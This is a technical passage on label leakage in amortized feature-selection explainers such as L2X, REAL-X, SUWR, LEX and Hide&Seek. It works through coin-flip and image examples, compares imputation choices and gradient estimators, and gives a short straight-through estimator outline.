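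Oosterhuis and colleagues tested for leakage using ten on/off features, with all 1,024 combinations equally likely, and a label equal to the square of the number of feature pairs in which both were on. The problem was small enough that they could compute, for any average mask size, the lowest error a selector can reach without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a single network that both selects and predicts, all had lower error than this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features. REAL-X's predictor was not trained on the selector's masks, so REAL-X presumably beat the limit by cherry-picking.

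### Choosing features without looking ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a method, SUWR, to rule out leakage completely. It starts with an empty mask. At each step, the selector reads only the features it has already opened and decides whether to stop or which feature to open next. It can't close a gate again, so a feature that is not in the final mask cannot have influenced the choice. In the coin example, SUWR would have to open c first and then a or b, so c would always appear in the explanation.

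On an artificial data set with a switch feature, SUWR selected 98% of the relevant features and always included the switch feature. Twenty percent of its selections were wrong, compared with 42% for REAL-X. It also predicted new data better than any of the four older methods, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.810, compared with 0.792 for INVASE and 0.748 for REAL-X. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that a leaking model has more ways to overfit.

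The drawback is that the selector makes its first choice before it has seen any of the input, so that choice must follow the same probabilities for every input. If an explanation may contain only one feature and all combinations of feature values are possible, Oosterhuis and colleagues show that no method can adapt the choice to the input without leakage. In text, where the important word can be anywhere, the first choice would often open a gate for an unimportant word. SUWR also runs the selector once per step, so for images of clothing it opened pixels in patches of nine to limit the number of steps.

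### Filling in what the mask removes

A code based on the mask's pattern works only if the predictor can detect which features are missing. LEX, the framework by Senetaire and colleagues, hides them by replacing removed features with random draws from a model of the data, conditioned on the kept features. In the example with two white corner pixels, the model would fill in the missing corner pixel with white, and the two masks would produce the same image.

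Leakage is possible even with hard masks and perfect conditional draws, because the selector can still decide which values to replace. Ellinson and colleagues argue that it is impossible in this case because the filled-in inputs follow the same distribution as real ones. But suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips and the label equals x₂. The selector always removes x₂ and keeps x₁ only if it equals x₂. The imputer replaces each removed flip with a new one, so the results look like ordinary pairs of coin flips. Yet the first flip now matches the label 75% of the time, although the original x₁ is independent of the label.

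A predictor trained on these inputs would have a loss of 0.562 instead of 0.693, with an average of 0.5 open gates. Keeping x₂ would be better here at any ordinary λ. But if the real evidence consisted of ten features that were useful only together, the trick would have a lower total of loss and gate penalty at λ = 0.1: 0.61, against 1.00 for keeping the evidence. Training the predictor separately from the selector would prevent this, because the predictor would learn to ignore x₁.

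In practice, filling in features with a learned model can still help a lot. Senetaire and colleagues first ran L2X, INVASE and REAL-X in their original form on the two-panel images, where a digit determines the label and the clothing beside it is irrelevant. Accuracy did not fall as the methods kept fewer pixels. The researchers take this as a sign that the masks encoded the label, since removing enough pixels should eventually remove the real evidence. LEX with conditional draws performed best when it kept about 10% of the pixels, roughly the area of the digit's strokes.

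They then gave the selector a predictor trained on random masks, as in REAL-X, fixed the share of kept pixels at 5%, and changed only the constant that replaced the removed pixels. Brightness in the original images runs from 0 to 1. The selected pixels changed drastically:

| Constant for removed pixels | What the selected pixels looked like |
|---|---|
| −1 | The digit, drawn in both panels |
| 0 | An attempt to recreate the whole image |
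| 1 or 3 | A negative of the digit, in the correct panel |

Filling the removed pixels with a constant of −1 makes the kept pixels stand out, so the selector can draw the digit on top of the clothing. The predictor recognizes the drawing because it looks like a digit, even though the predictor never trained on the selector's masks. Senetaire and colleagues say one can consider this cheating. When random draws filled the removed pixels instead, the selections depended much less on which model supplied the values.

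In the same study, switching between REINFORCE, Gumbel-softmax and REBAR made little difference to accuracy or to the share of selected pixels in the correct panel, for a given number of selected pixels. The constant used to replace removed pixels therefore mattered far more than the gradient estimator.

There is no simple rule for choosing the constant. Jethani and colleagues recommend a value that never occurs in the data, although they used 0 themselves. On an artificial data set with features centered on 0, Senetaire and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when the constant was below −1 or above 1. On the two-panel digits, the best constant was 3, well outside the range of the data. For detecting smiles in photographs of faces, the choice of constant made no difference to the REAL-X version, and conditional draws did about as well as a constant.

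### Why a conditional imputer needs hard masks

A conditional imputer can't work with half-open gates, because it must know which pixels to draw. Senetaire and colleagues therefore use a straight-through step that rounds each soft gate at 0.5 before the imputer receives it. If the number of pixels is fixed, they keep the top k instead. In outline, the step looks like this:

```python
z_soft = relaxed_bernoulli(theta)
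z_hard = (z_soft > 0.5).float()
x_fill = imputer.sample(x, z_hard)
z = z_hard + (z_soft - z_soft.detach())
x_in = z * x + (1 - z) * x_fill
```

They apply the same rounding to the relaxed samples inside REBAR, which can cost REBAR its guarantee of zero bias.

In this outline, the slope for a gate is the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel times the difference between the pixel's true value and the drawn one. If the imputer draws the true value, the gate's slope is zero. That is reasonable, because a pixel that the others already predict doesn't need to be in the explanation. But opening a gate also gives the imputer another true pixel value, which changes what it draws for the remaining pixels. The slope doesn't include this effect, so it understates the value of a pixel that mainly helps the imputer complete the rest of the digit. A score-function estimator includes the effect because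 it uses the loss of the whole filled-in image.

This remedy for leakage therefore works only with score-function and straight-through estimators, including ReinMax. With these estimators, the predictor receives only hard masks, so fractional gate values can't leak information either.

### Random replacements in Hide&Seek

Hide&Seek keeps its soft masks and trains the selector and predictor together. To guard against leakage, it blends a random value into each feature, so a removed feature looks like an ordinary value rather than a gap.

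In the three data sets with a switch feature, Hide&Seek had a median rate of 100% for selecting it, the same as REAL-X. When Ellinson and colleagues raised the correlation between every pair of features in steps from 0 to 0.9, the average rate stayed at 99.4% or higher. Higher correlation makes the test more demanding because independent replacements become easier to spot. For two features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a variance of 0.2. If one is replaced, the variance rises to 2. The predictor could have learned to use this change to detect replaced features, but apparently did not.

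Ellinson and colleagues also tried knockoffs, which are replacement values that preserve the correlations between features. Knockoffs did no better than independent draws, and on one data set they reduced the share of relevant features found from 98% to 89%. The theory behind knockoffs assumes that the mask is chosen without looking at the data, but a selector does look at the data, as the researchers acknowledge.

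These tests check only whether the switch feature appears in the explanation, so they would not detect a code in the gate values. Such a code is possible even with random replacements. If a feature and its replacement are independent and each have a variance of 1, the blend has a variance of m² + (1−m)², which is 1 for a closed gate and 0.5 for a half-open one. Suppose the selector set 100 useless features to m = 0.49 for class A and to 0 for class B. The predictor could then tell the classes apart with about 99% accuracy from the spread of the blended values. The explanation would list none of the 100 features, because every gate is below the cutoff of 0.5. Ellinson and colleagues used a λ of 0.3 for their artificial data and divided it by the number of features. With that setting, this code would add an average penalty of only 0.07.
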